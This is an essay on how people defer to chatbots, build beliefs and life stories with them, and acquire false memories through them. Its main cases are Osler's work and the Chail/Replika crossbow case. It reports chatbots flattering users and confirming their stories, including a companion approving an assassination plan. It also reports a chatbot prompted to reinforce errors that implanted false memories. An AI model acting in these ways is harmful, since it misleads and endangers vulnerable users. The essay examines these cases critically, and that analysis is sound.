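Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions about medicines depend on something in the user's medical history, such as a kidney problem, that she has not mentioned. The assistant gets 78 of the other 80 right but only 12 of these 20, so its total is still 90. The user is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, so she gets 14 of the 20. If she can tell which questions depend on her history, she should trust her own answers to those and defer to the assistant on the rest.

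| What the user does | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 70 |
| Sides with herself in half of the disagreements, at random | 80 |
| Trusts herself on 20 questions picked at random | 86 |
| Always defers | 90 |
| Trusts herself on exactly the 20 questions that turn on her history | 92 |

Compared with always deferring, she gets two more answers right if she knows when the assistant fails, and four fewer if she only thinks she knows. To do better overall, at least 15 of the 20 questions she picks must really depend on her history. This is a strong point in favour of preemption, because people who override a better source usually believe they have a special reason, and they have to be right about that most of the time to do better than if they had deferred.

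The example also favours the total-evidence view in another way. If the user knows about her kidneys, Lange suggests that she give the assistant the missing information and ask again, rather than choose between its answer and her own. This could beat 92. She has no reason to do it under strict preemption, because she has stopped counting her own reasons.

The risk in asking again is that she may pass on her opinion along with her medical history. Suppose the assistant repeats her answer half the time when she has stated it, and otherwise works as before. It then gets about 80 questions right instead of 90. An answer they agree on is now only about 80% likely to be right, down from 95%. She would do better to state the facts and keep her guess to herself until the assistant has answered.

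Users need some way to tell the hard questions from the others. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for cases where no correct answer is available for comparison. The certificate uses tests of the model's behaviour to classify each recommendation as unsupported in the user's situation, supported only once certain details are filled in, supported throughout the situation, or supported beyond it as well. Advice that two medicines are safe together if the user's kidneys are healthy would presumably fall into the second category. This label would be more useful to the user than an overall accuracy score because it applies to the specific answer they received.

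### Is there any other reason to think for oneself?

So far, the user has little reason to work anything out herself when a better source is available. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, treats this as a puzzle, because a person who outsources nearly all her thinking seems to be missing something, even if she does it out of love for the truth. In one example, Luna learns the chemical formula of caffeine from a friend who is a chemist. She could try to work it out from measurements, but she would probably get them wrong. Similarly, if an amateur baker wants a perfect dessert and Martha Stewart offers to make it, the baker should let her.

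Matheson's solution is that thinking for oneself can bring understanding. Dana, a logic student, knows that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B" because her professor told her. Later she thinks it through and sees why it is true. Matheson holds that she could not have gained this understanding merely by taking her professor's word for it. A teacher or a chatbot can explain the rule, but the student has to understand it herself.

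Having the reasons also helps when new evidence arrives. Bill believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine, and then hears that certain studies were badly flawed. He doesn't know whether his source relied on those studies, so he can't tell whether to change his mind. A chatbot user who asked only for the verdict is in the same position. But she can also ask for the evidence, and an assistant will keep answering such questions for longer than most experts would.

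Matheson thinks that even failed inquiries can be worthwhile. In one example, Pam, a philosophy student, spends a summer studying what makes someone the same person over time. She cannot settle the question, which is unsurprising because experts disagree about it, but she comes to understand the debate and may learn something about the limits of her own abilities.

Matheson argues only against *mere* deference, where a person takes the answer and never looks at the reasons. Deferring to experts is still the best route to correct answers. A user can accept the assistant's answer about her medicines now and ask later how they interact.

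Insisting on checking things oneself can also be a fault. Someone who won't believe that his partner has fed the dogs until he has examined the evidence fails to trust her when he should, and Matheson thinks such distrust can wrong the speaker. If chatbots are not testifiers, a user who checks their answers wrongs nobody, so this objection to checking does not apply.

### The case for dependence

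Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that the ideal of thinking for oneself is misconceived. He imagines a planet where philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" but explain that, properly understood, it often requires listening respectfully. Levy thinks the name "intellectual autonomy" is almost as misleading. Philosophers who praise intellectual autonomy are quick to say that it includes relying on others appropriately, but the name still makes independence sound like the normal case. Levy thinks it lends support to people on social media who urge others to "do your own research".

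Levy would replace it with "intellectual interdependence", a disposition to think with and consult other people. One of his examples is someone who is confident that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. She looks too independent, because nobody can know this yet. Levy says she needs to defer better, because a layperson can learn that nobody knows only by listening to experts in several fields.

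Levy also criticises Roberts and Wood's demanding version of autonomy, in which a person makes an intellectual tradition her own by understanding it deeply. Hardly anyone manages this outside a narrow area. People regularly overestimate how well they could explain things, and even those with some college science slip back into intuitive ideas that contradict what they learned. Levy sees the overestimate as a side effect of sensibly treating access to other people's explanations as if it were one's own understanding.

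Levy thinks good deference is always active. A person who defers well looks for signs of competence and considers whether the experts agree, whether the speaker shares her values, and whether the claim is plausible. Levy concedes that independent thinkers might contribute something that interdependent ones would not, since people who see themselves as part of a group may keep their doubts to themselves. But he argues that dissent works best when institutions such as peer review give people a way to express it.

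In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, an open-access book published in October 2026, Carter and Levy extend the argument to technology. They hold that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools, because people manage their beliefs and attention through relationships and institutions. On this view, someone who asks an assistant for the best case against her own opinion may be governing her mind well.

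Carter argued in an earlier book, *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), that knowledge requires autonomy. Tweedt explains in a review of the book, also titled *Autonomous knowledge*, that for Carter a belief must come about through the person, and not be compelled by an external device, to count as knowledge. The two positions are compatible, because a person can depend on a device that doesn't compel her to believe anything.

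This is a powerful defence of dependence in general, but it supports relying on a chatbot only as far as users can defer to it in the ways Levy considers good. Some of these work poorly with chatbots, because fluency is weak evidence of a chatbot's competence and one assistant's answer is not a consensus, even if the assistant was trained on many people's writing. Levy says that people need someone else's help to find out that the sources around them are unreliable. Likewise, a user will often need a pharmacist, or a friend who had a bad experience, to learn which questions about medicines an assistant gets wrong.

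### Reliable answers without understanding

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that language models can be reliable sources without grasping the basis for the information they pass on, a basis that people established earlier. Hila reserves the word "knowledge" for beliefs with reflective justification, which requires people to understand why a claim counts as true or, where they don't, to keep assessing whether their sources are reliable. In Hila's view, people also have a duty to do this within their own areas of competence.

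For a single user, this standard is less strict than it sounds. A patient who has good grounds for trusting her source can meet it without understanding cardiology, which puts Hila fairly close to Hardwig. Hila's more interesting claim is that if correct answers are always available, people across a community have less incentive to understand anything, and fewer of them will hold the reasons on which everyone else relies. A customer can safely take a pharmacist's word about her medicines, but it would be a problem if the pharmacist and everyone else who might have corrected the chatbot were taking the chatbot's word. Hila's argument is theoretical, and division of labour may prevent this outcome, since a society needs only some people to understand each subject.

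Deference is harder to defend on questions of value, such as the earlier example of eating meat. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy*, the page of a research project that Levy leads with Carter, similarly distinguishes the question of whether vaccines are safe from the question of whether the community's welfare should come before the individual's. The track-record argument gives little support for deference on questions of value, because there is no agreed list of correct answers against which to score the expert or the chatbot. Yet a user can ask an assistant both kinds of question in one conversation and get equally confident answers.

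A user may also defer without meaning to. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, argues that talking a question through with a language model can help people consider the relevant reasons more fully. But a user may too quickly accept the model's wording as what she "really" wanted to say. If the wording has changed her view, she has taken on a belief from the assistant while thinking that it only helped her express her own.

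## Can a person and a chatbot hold a belief together?

A person and a chatbot probably cannot hold a belief together, because only the person clearly has beliefs. They can still build one together, and the difference is easy to miss because the user may not know which parts of her view came from her.

Someone who says that a user shares a belief with an assistant could mean any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

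- The assistant caused the belief.
- The exchange with the assistant partly stores or sustains the belief.
- The user and the assistant jointly hold the belief.

It is often clear that a chatbot caused a person's belief. The newcomer to Cambridge shopped at Waitrose because a chatbot suggested it, but from then on the belief was hers and would have survived if she had deleted the app. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can be stored outside a person's head, and about what it takes for two parties to hold one together.

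### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. Players of the computer game Tetris fit falling shapes into gaps, and they often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1,000. Clark and Chalmers count turning the shape on the screen as part of the player's thinking, because nobody would hesitate to call it thinking if it happened in the head.

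Clark and Chalmers then make the bolder claim that a person's beliefs can be stored in a notebook. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds "53rd Street", and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if Otto had a physically identical twin whose notebook read "51st Street", the twin would believe that the museum was on 51st Street.

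They list the features of Otto's case that make this plausible:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory.

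### Does an assistant work like the notebook?

Whether an assistant is a constant in someone's life depends on the user. Few people consult one about everything, but someone who consults it before nearly every message to her partner could meet this condition for that subject. The case is weaker if she often acts without consulting it.

An assistant on the user's phone seems easily available, but it usually composes its answer when she asks, whereas Otto's notebook contains the words "53rd Street" before he opens it. The assistant's answer can vary with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and chance. If it gives the right street 95% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is only about 60%. If the user's belief were whatever the assistant would tell her, it could change from 53rd Street to 51st Street overnight without her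 learning or forgetting anything. It is more natural to say that she has a source that is sometimes wrong.

Many users seem to endorse a chatbot's answers automatically. Otto can do this fairly safely with his notebook, because he approved each entry when he wrote it, but a user who does it with a new answer has never assessed that answer.

A new answer therefore fails the condition of past endorsement. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about that condition, but dropping it would have an odd result. A user who trusted her assistant on everything would already believe whatever it would tell her, including the populations of towns she has never heard of. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their conditions for most people.

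Saved information is a better candidate for a shared belief. If a user tells an assistant with memory that she is allergic to penicillin, and it saves a note and repeats it when she later asks, the note works much like an entry in Otto's notebook, though the assistant may reword it or combine it with something she never said.

If an assistant did store part of someone's belief, asking it again would check the belief no better than trying to remember it again. Otto's twin, whose notebook gives the wrong address for the museum, would still walk to 51st Street after rereading it.

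### Thinking with a tool

The exchange might sustain a belief without storing it. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025 preprint; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026) uses actors at the Globe Theatre to explain distributed cognition, the view that thinking can spread across people and things. The actors used props, diagrams and their positions on stage to keep an enormous number of parts in mind. The stage did not contain their lines, but they could hardly have managed without it. Osler treats distributed cognition as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as how accessible and personalised the tool is and how much the person trusts it, so a regular user's assistant scores highly, unlike a tourist's metro map.

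An assistant qualifies more easily on this view, but the claim is now about thinking rather than belief. Clark and Chalmers separated the claim that thinking extends into the world from the claim that beliefs do. A user may work out an opinion with an assistant and still hold the finished opinion in her own head. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object even to the claim about thinking, arguing that a tool can be closely connected to a thought process without being part of it. Osler's account of how errors develop doesn't depend on settling this dispute, and Osler says that readers who reject distributed cognition can still learn from it.

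### A tool that also agrees

Osler imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot instead of a notebook. Otto asks it to remind him of his favourite places in New York, and its list includes the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which does not exist, so he searches Manhattan for it. If the chatbot also produces a picture of him at the museum, he may seem to remember visiting. Osler says Otto is then hallucinating *with* the chatbot, because its error has become part of his remembering.

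Osler is more interested in errors that start with the user. A notebook can store a false belief but cannot agree with it. A chatbot is both a thinking tool and a "quasi-Other", meaning that people experience it as partly like another person. Users can have this experience even when they know they are talking to a machine. The philosopher Don Ihde used a similar term for people's relations with technology in general, and Heersmink and colleagues also apply it to chatbots.

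Agreement matters because people use each other to check what is real. When Osler hears a ringing, she asks her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is only her tinnitus. Couples also remember events together and can correct each other's mistakes or make each other more confident in a false memory.

An assistant cannot hear the ringing, and often has only the user's description of her life. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to retrieve a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts that the inheritance exists and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. As with the coffee theory, the reply looks like outside advice but repeats the user's own story. In Osler's main case, a man's chatbot companion encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it too was both a planning tool and an approving companion.

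This explains how a chatbot's agreement could do more than rereading a diary, but Osler does not measure how much confidence it adds. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) similarly proposes that AI may help construct delusional ideas, and presents this as a framework that still needs testing.

Making assistants less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem. A more sceptical assistant could ask for evidence of the vault, but, as Osler points out, it does not know the user's mother. A human lawyer would also have to start from the client's story, but could ask to see documents before taking it further.

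### Common ground and joint commitment

In any conversation, people take many things for granted together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker called this common ground, which is roughly what everyone accepts, at least for the time being, and recognises that the others accept. If a woman says that her sister is late again, her listener will normally accept that she has a sister and that the sister has been late before. People can accept something in this sense without believing it, as when a couple planning a picnic assume that it won't rain.

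*The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) draws on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who distinguished what people share through a culture or profession from what they share through experiences together. An assistant can usually follow what cardiologists or cricket fans take for granted, but it has not shared experiences with the user, such as waiting for a sister who was late.

If it is doubtful whether an assistant has beliefs, it is also doubtful whether it can accept anything. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, observes that theories of conversation rely on speakers' intentions and beliefs, which chatbots seem to lack. David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it believed something. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers must eventually decide whether a language model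 has actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

Assumptions can be taken for granted in a conversation whether or not a person and a chatbot can hold a belief together. On Stalnaker's account, a speaker presupposes what she believes to be common ground, and she can be wrong about what is. A user can therefore presuppose that she and the assistant agree about her sister, even if the assistant accepts nothing at all. Her assumptions also stay in the conversation and keep influencing the replies. This is enough for a shared frame, which is the set of assumptions, labels and storylines that have come to be taken for granted in a conversation.

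A user need not accept everything the assistant adds to the frame. Caulfield, in *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, suggests that users treat a reply as a proposal for the common ground and ask for evidence before accepting it. Even a wrong answer can teach the user a good deal this way. But the assistant may also misunderstand the user, and the misunderstanding may go undetected. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) notes that the systems of that time usually guessed what a user meant instead of checking.

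Margaret Gilbert's account of shared belief is more demanding. Suppose a hiring committee believes that one candidate is the best. For Gilbert, this means its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Roughly, they are committed to speaking and acting together as a single believer would. A member who tells outsiders the opposite, without making clear that she is speaking only for herself, has let the others down, and they are entitled to complain. She cannot cancel the commitment on her own. But she can privately prefer another candidate, because a group belief in Gilbert's sense does not require every member to believe it personally.

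The user and the assistant here do not hold a joint belief in Gilbert's sense because neither is committed to the other, even if the assistant would not need beliefs of its own to share one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that a commitment generally limits what someone goes on to consider, and doubts that a chatbot's way of producing text commits it to particular outcomes. If the user's sister described the same quarrel in a new conversation, the same model might take her side without breaking any promise to the first user. Developers could make it more consistent, but it still would not owe either sister its loyalty. The user isn't bound either, since she can delete the conversation without asking the assistant to release her.

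### A shared belief with only one believer

If the assistant has no beliefs, a user who talks as though it agrees with her may be pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Users can treat text as speech even if nobody meant anything by it, just as an actor can use a banana as a dagger even though nobody grew it for that purpose.

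Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking, but Mallory thinks she was engaged in make-believe. Murray Shanahan and colleagues attribute role-play to the language model, describing the assistant as a character it plays.

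These accounts show that someone can talk to a chatbot as if to a friend without mistaking what it is, but they do not show that she is pretending about everything else. In Mallory's example of learning from make-believe, people imagine Italy as a boot to remember that the town of Crotone is on the arch, and they really believe it is there. A user can likewise pretend that the chatbot is her friend and sincerely believe what the "friend" says about her sister.

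In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) argue that some users cannot easily stop treating a chatbot as a person. Its words imply someone who understands and remembers them, but Brosnahan and Lipińska assume that no such person exists. They call this conflict ontological dissonance. Most users deal with it by treating the chatbot as a tool. A lonely or distressed user may instead look for an explanation that keeps the relationship intact. For example, if the chatbot tells her that it doesn't understand things as people do, she may decide that its makers restrict what it can say.

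Brosnahan and Lipińska compare this with a double bind, in which a person faces conflicting demands and cannot comfortably leave. Their example is a child whose parent asks for a hug while emotionally withdrawing. The child cannot respond to both signals, and walking away feels like a loss. A user who has confided in a chatbot for months may similarly find it painful to leave, but carrying on requires her to ignore what she knows about the chatbot.

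Brosnahan and Lipińska model the result on *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people in a close relationship. In their version, the user supplies the belief and the emotion, while the assistant supplies confirmation and continuity. The two have the form of a relationship but don't share a belief. They think a friend's disagreement has force partly because it may put the friendship at risk. Because an assistant risks no relationship when it disagrees, they expect its objections to seem merely procedural.

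That seems too strong as a general claim. People routinely accept corrections from a spell-checker, which also has nothing to lose. The claim is more plausible for users who are already attached to a chatbot, but Brosnahan and Lipińska's case is philosophical, and their example of a disclaimer failing is a stylised conversation based on patterns in earlier reports.

Nielsen and Osler (*Rethinking AI Psychosis*, 2026) object to the comparison with *folie à deux* because, in the classic description, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone else, and a chatbot is not psychotic. This is a good objection to the idea that chatbots pass on delusions of their own, but it is weaker against Brosnahan and Lipińska, who already say that the user is the only believer.

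### Existential drift

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues use the term "epistemic drift" for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge. Nielsen, at the University of Copenhagen, and Osler, at the University of Exeter, think that focusing on beliefs misses a deeper change. They call it "existential drift", a gradual shift in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary.

Nielsen and Osler draw on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, used "lifeworld" for the world as people ordinarily live in it, already familiar and full of meaning. A chair looks like something to sit on and something that other people could see too. Other people's perspectives add to one's own and sometimes correct it, which helps make the world feel objective. Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot has no perspective of its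 own but can still feel like company. Someone who relies on it may still feel part of a shared world while her outlook becomes more private.

For example, a man who discusses his workplace with an assistant every evening might start to experience the office as a place of secret maneuvering, where a closed door or a short email has a meaning that only he and the assistant recognize. He need not have any delusional beliefs, and some of his suspicions may be correct. Nielsen and Osler do not think existential drift is necessarily psychosis.

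The idea is hard to test because, from the outside, a changed sense of reality may look just like a change in many connected beliefs. A religious conversion or a new job can also change what seems ordinary, so the concept needs a way to tell drift from such changes. Nielsen and Osler say the evidence on "AI psychosis" so far consists of anecdotes, case reports and commentaries.

Their contrast between chatbots and people also needs qualifying. An assistant can suggest how the man's manager might explain the short email, because it has learned from what many people have written about work. But he would need a colleague to tell him that everyone got the same email.

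### What it takes to build a belief together

A co-constructed belief is one that the user and the assistant developed together over several turns. Each must contribute something that changes the content of the belief, and later turns must build on earlier ones. The user must also come to believe the result; otherwise, she has only been brainstorming. The assistant doesn't have to believe anything, and the belief can be true.

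Suppose Priya tells an assistant that her manager left her out of a meeting and that she wonders whether he is losing interest in her work. The assistant replies that people sometimes call this "quiet sidelining" and asks how long it has been going on. It has given her guess a name and assumed that there is a pattern. Priya then remembers two other meetings.

She also mentions that she corrected her manager's sales figures in front of the team in March. The assistant suggests that he may have felt threatened, which would explain the timing. Her guess now includes a possible motive for him. When she asks what to do, the assistant recommends keeping a dated record of each time he excludes her, sending her work directly to senior staff and looking for vacancies in other departments.

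Priya supplied the suspicion and the facts about her office, and the assistant added the label, the link with March and the plan. She had never connected the correction with the meetings, and the assistant knew nothing about either until she mentioned them. None of its replies was outrageous. It said only that her manager *may* have felt threatened, but by the time they discussed vacancies, they were both treating this as settled.

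Priya could be right about her manager, but she and the assistant never tested her suspicion. Her plan to record the meetings she misses may make it harder to test, because the record will leave out the ones she attends. The assistant could have asked at the start who else was missing from the invitation list. If Priya had looked and found that only budget holders were on it, she and the assistant might have concluded that her manager had not singled her out. They would have built that belief together too, but they would have based it on a list that neither of them wrote.

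## What happens to a person's account of their own life when a chatbot helps to write it?

A chatbot can influence which events a person remembers, how she explains them and what she does next, so it can change her life as well as her account of it. Whether this is good for her depends largely on whether the account still fits the facts, and it is harder to check an account of oneself than an account of a manager.

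Priya could have looked up who else was missing from the invitation list. Suppose she now tells the assistant that she is always left out. She says a teacher and her last employer both overlooked her, and she has concluded that people push her aside when she is right. This is a self-narrative, an account of who she is and how the events of her life connect, and no single list could settle whether it is true.

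In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that people make themselves into persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. Most of the time the story stays in the background and shows in what a person expects, regrets and takes responsibility for. Schechtman sets two constraints on it:

- Articulation: the person must be able to explain, at least when someone asks, why she did what she did and how it fits into her life.
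- Reality: the story must fit basic facts about the world. Small slips of memory are acceptable, but a man who sincerely believes that he is Napoleon fails.

Another philosopher, Galen Strawson, objects that some people live perfectly well without experiencing their lives as stories. He may be right, but many people do tell such stories and act on them.

A chatbot can turn a few remarks about school and work into a fluent explanation of a person's life within seconds, but this doesn't make the explanation more accurate. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes a professional author who used a language model to draft a gift book about her own life, with 366 daily first-person entries and almost 200,000 words. According to her records, the model had only a template and a quotation for each day, so it had little basis for the scenes it wrote as her memories. She caught the problem before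 publication and checked the scenes against an independent record of her life.

### Why a life story is hard to check

Memory is selective. *Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate the dead, describes how people also revisit past events as they gain experience and produce new versions that make a more coherent story. Software can be selective too, and Osler uses the term "narrative railroading" for the way algorithms steer people towards a particular understanding of themselves. For example, Apple Photos may combine several years of family Christmases into a montage with sentimental music. The quarrels are missing, perhaps because the software left them out or because nobody photographed them.

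Osler, drawing on the philosopher Regina Fabry, points out that other people's questions also direct attention to some parts of an experience and let others fade. When the assistant asked Priya how long she had been sidelined, she remembered two more missed meetings. She would probably have remembered meetings she had attended if it had asked about those instead.

Motives are harder to check than events such as meetings. Priya may have corrected her manager's figures because they were wrong, because she wanted her colleagues to notice, or both, and she may not know which. As with the Swiss vault, the assistant has only the user's description. In the Nautilus interview *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler adds that an assistant has to take some of what users say about themselves at face value, because nobody would keep using one that questioned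 everything.

People can also make a self-narrative true by acting on it. If Priya believes people push her aside, she may stop speaking in meetings, and her colleagues may then stop inviting her. Someone who decides she is good at speaking up may become good at it through practice.

Some parts of a self-narrative are true or false, and others are choices of emphasis. Whether Priya missed three meetings is a matter of fact. So is whether this *always* happens, which she could test by counting, and whether her manager felt threatened, though even he may be unsure. Calling March the most important month of her career is mostly a choice of emphasis, and she could reasonably have picked the month of a promotion. A resolution to speak up more is not yet true or false. Emphasis can still mislead, because a selection of true events can suggest something false, as the Christmas montage does.

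### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Osler argues that Sarai's approval helped Chail's delusion feel like a shared reality. People often do not act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that this approval may help explain why Chail did.

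*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives reason to doubt that speculation. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021. He applied for military and police jobs that spring, some of them to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so he was already acting on the plan when he first spoke to Sarai.

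Chail also supplied the grievance and the identity. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, in which British troops killed as many as 1,500 Indians, according to Fortune (2023). He called himself Darth Chailus, a Sith lord, after the villains of *Star Wars*. The table combines the judge's dated record with replies that BreakingNews.ie and The New Daily (2023) reported. The last column is an interpretation.

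| December 2021 | What Chail supplied | What Sarai supplied | What this may have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | He was an assassin, and wanted to know if he was still loved | Love and admiration | Acceptance of an identity he hid from others |
| 11th | He would probably die achieving his purpose | A wish to prevent this, and the claim that his purpose was to live | A different purpose |
| 13th | A worry that he was mad, delusional or insecure | Reassurance that he was not | A reason to dismiss his own doubt |
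| 17th | His purpose was to assassinate the Queen | Praise for his wisdom and training | Approval of the goal and confidence in his ability |
| 22nd | A question about acting earlier than planned | Reassurance that this would be all right | Encouragement about the timing |
| 24th | He would die the next day | A promise not to let him, but agreement that they would be united in death | Support for the reward he expected |

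The encouraging replies gave him no evidence. Sarai praised his training, for example, but he wrote in his journal that he had average fitness and no combat experience.

Chail did have doubts. On 18 December he suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard accepted that Chail sometimes tested reality like this, but gave weight to the argument that he did not accept the results. Chail was also relying on Sarai to test what Sarai had told him. By his own account he had been lying to almost everyone else, so no one who knew him knew enough to object.

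Chail could articulate his story, as Schechtman requires, and did so at length in his journal. The story failed her reality constraint because he was not a Sith lord and Sarai was not an angel he could join after death. But the massacre had happened, and he could be angry about it without believing anything false.

Osler concentrates on Sarai's encouragement, but Sarai may also have helped to stop Chail. He told police two months later that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. A purpose is partly something a person adopts, so Chail could have made either version of his purpose true by acting on it.

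It is hard to say how much difference Sarai made. The BBC (2023) reported that a prosecution psychiatrist, Nigel Blackwood, saw no "fundamental breach with reality", while Christian Brown, who treated Chail, diagnosed psychosis. But Blackwood thought the chatbot's support may have strengthened Chail's intentions, and Brown thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day but had first thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting with treatment in hospital.

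The case also shows how unreliable a person's own account can be. In his journal Chail traced the plan back to his schooldays. In April 2022 he said that after his arrest he had made everything sound "bigger than it was", and he later told Brown that he had planned for two or three months. He kept the journal as a draft email and may have rewritten entries to fit a particular story. He could not revise the dates on his job applications, online searches, crossbow receipt or messages to Sarai. The chat log is therefore a better record than the journal of what he was saying that December, though it does not show whether what he said was true.

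### Can a conversation change what someone remembers?

People gave each other false memories long before chatbots existed. In the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" experiment, 25% of participants came to report a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping mall. A larger replication found 35%. Scoboria and colleagues reanalysed eight such studies with 423 participants and found false memories in 30.4% of cases. The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal information and participants had to imagine the event but weren't shown a photograph of it. This is a concern with chatbots because users tell them a lot of personal information.

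In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues tested eyewitness memory by showing 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. They divided the participants into four groups. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. These questions came from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

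The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. If a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle.

| Group | False memories at once (out of five) | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0.54 | 1.02 |
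| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language-model chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The misleading questions alone had a large effect. Comparing the two chatbots gives the closest estimate of what affirmation added, about half a false memory per person. People who had used the language-model chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who were not questioned. Their false memories were still there a week later, but the gap between the two groups narrowed because the unquestioned group's memories got worse on their own. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when it is told to agree, but not how often ordinary assistants do this.

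*Slip Through the Chat*, a later study by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), tested other ways of introducing errors. In it, 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with GPT-4o, which was either honest or misleading. The misleading discussion produced the most false memories. But as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, it also left people least confident in what they recalled, unlike in the robbery experiment. Hedrih adds that participants had no personal connection to the material and took the test immediately.

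Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok (2024) studied how people's memories change when they see AI-altered versions of images they saw earlier. The MIT Media Lab reports that, among 200 participants, videos made from edited images produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the unedited images. An app that turns old family photographs into cheerful videos could plausibly distort someone's memory of a childhood holiday in the same way.

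People can also forget where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people produced ideas and texts with or without AI and later had to recall the source of each. They were less accurate when AI had been involved, especially if they had done part of the work themselves. The tasks were not autobiographical, but the same confusion could affect a life story. If Priya forgets that the assistant came up with "quiet sidelining", she may later believe she thought of it herself.

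These experiments planted details of a robbery or an article, and changing someone's whole view of her life may be harder. But an assistant's suggestions about a person's life are usually plausible. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports a study in which highly plausible events produced many more false beliefs, but only when people were told that the event had happened just once.

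### Epistemic identity

People also have a view of themselves as thinkers, roughly as people who inquire and form beliefs. Strahovnik and Centa Strahovnik (2025) discuss this as "epistemic identity" in *Talking and Thinking with AI*. They argue that talking to chatbots can change it, along with virtues such as curiosity, intellectual humility and open-mindedness. These conversations also raise the question of who is responsible for a belief that a person reached with a chatbot's help.

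In the Nautilus interview, Osler says that she often comes away from a chatbot thinking that it is cleverer than she is and that she cannot trust her own judgement, although she has every reason to think otherwise. Someone who comes to see herself this way may stop checking the chatbot's answers. Flattery could cause the opposite mistake, because a user whose every idea is praised may start to think that she needs no one else's opinion.

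Strahovnik and Centa Strahovnik recommend habits of reflection that preserve a person's autonomy and responsibility, but they do not conclude that people should think alone. They want to rethink epistemic identity partly around good collaboration with AI. This seems sensible, since everyone's view of themselves as a thinker already depends partly on teachers and friends. Their argument is conceptual, though, and they do not measure how much people's self-image changes.

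### How a co-writer can help

People have always had help with their life stories. A therapist may help a patient see that she was not to blame for something that happened when she was six, which corrects a false belief. A friend may point out that someone's bad year was also the year they changed careers, which changes the emphasis. Diarists do some of this for themselves. In expressive writing, a method the psychologist James Pennebaker developed, people write privately about upsetting experiences for a few short sessions. Across many randomised trials, it has had small benefits on average.

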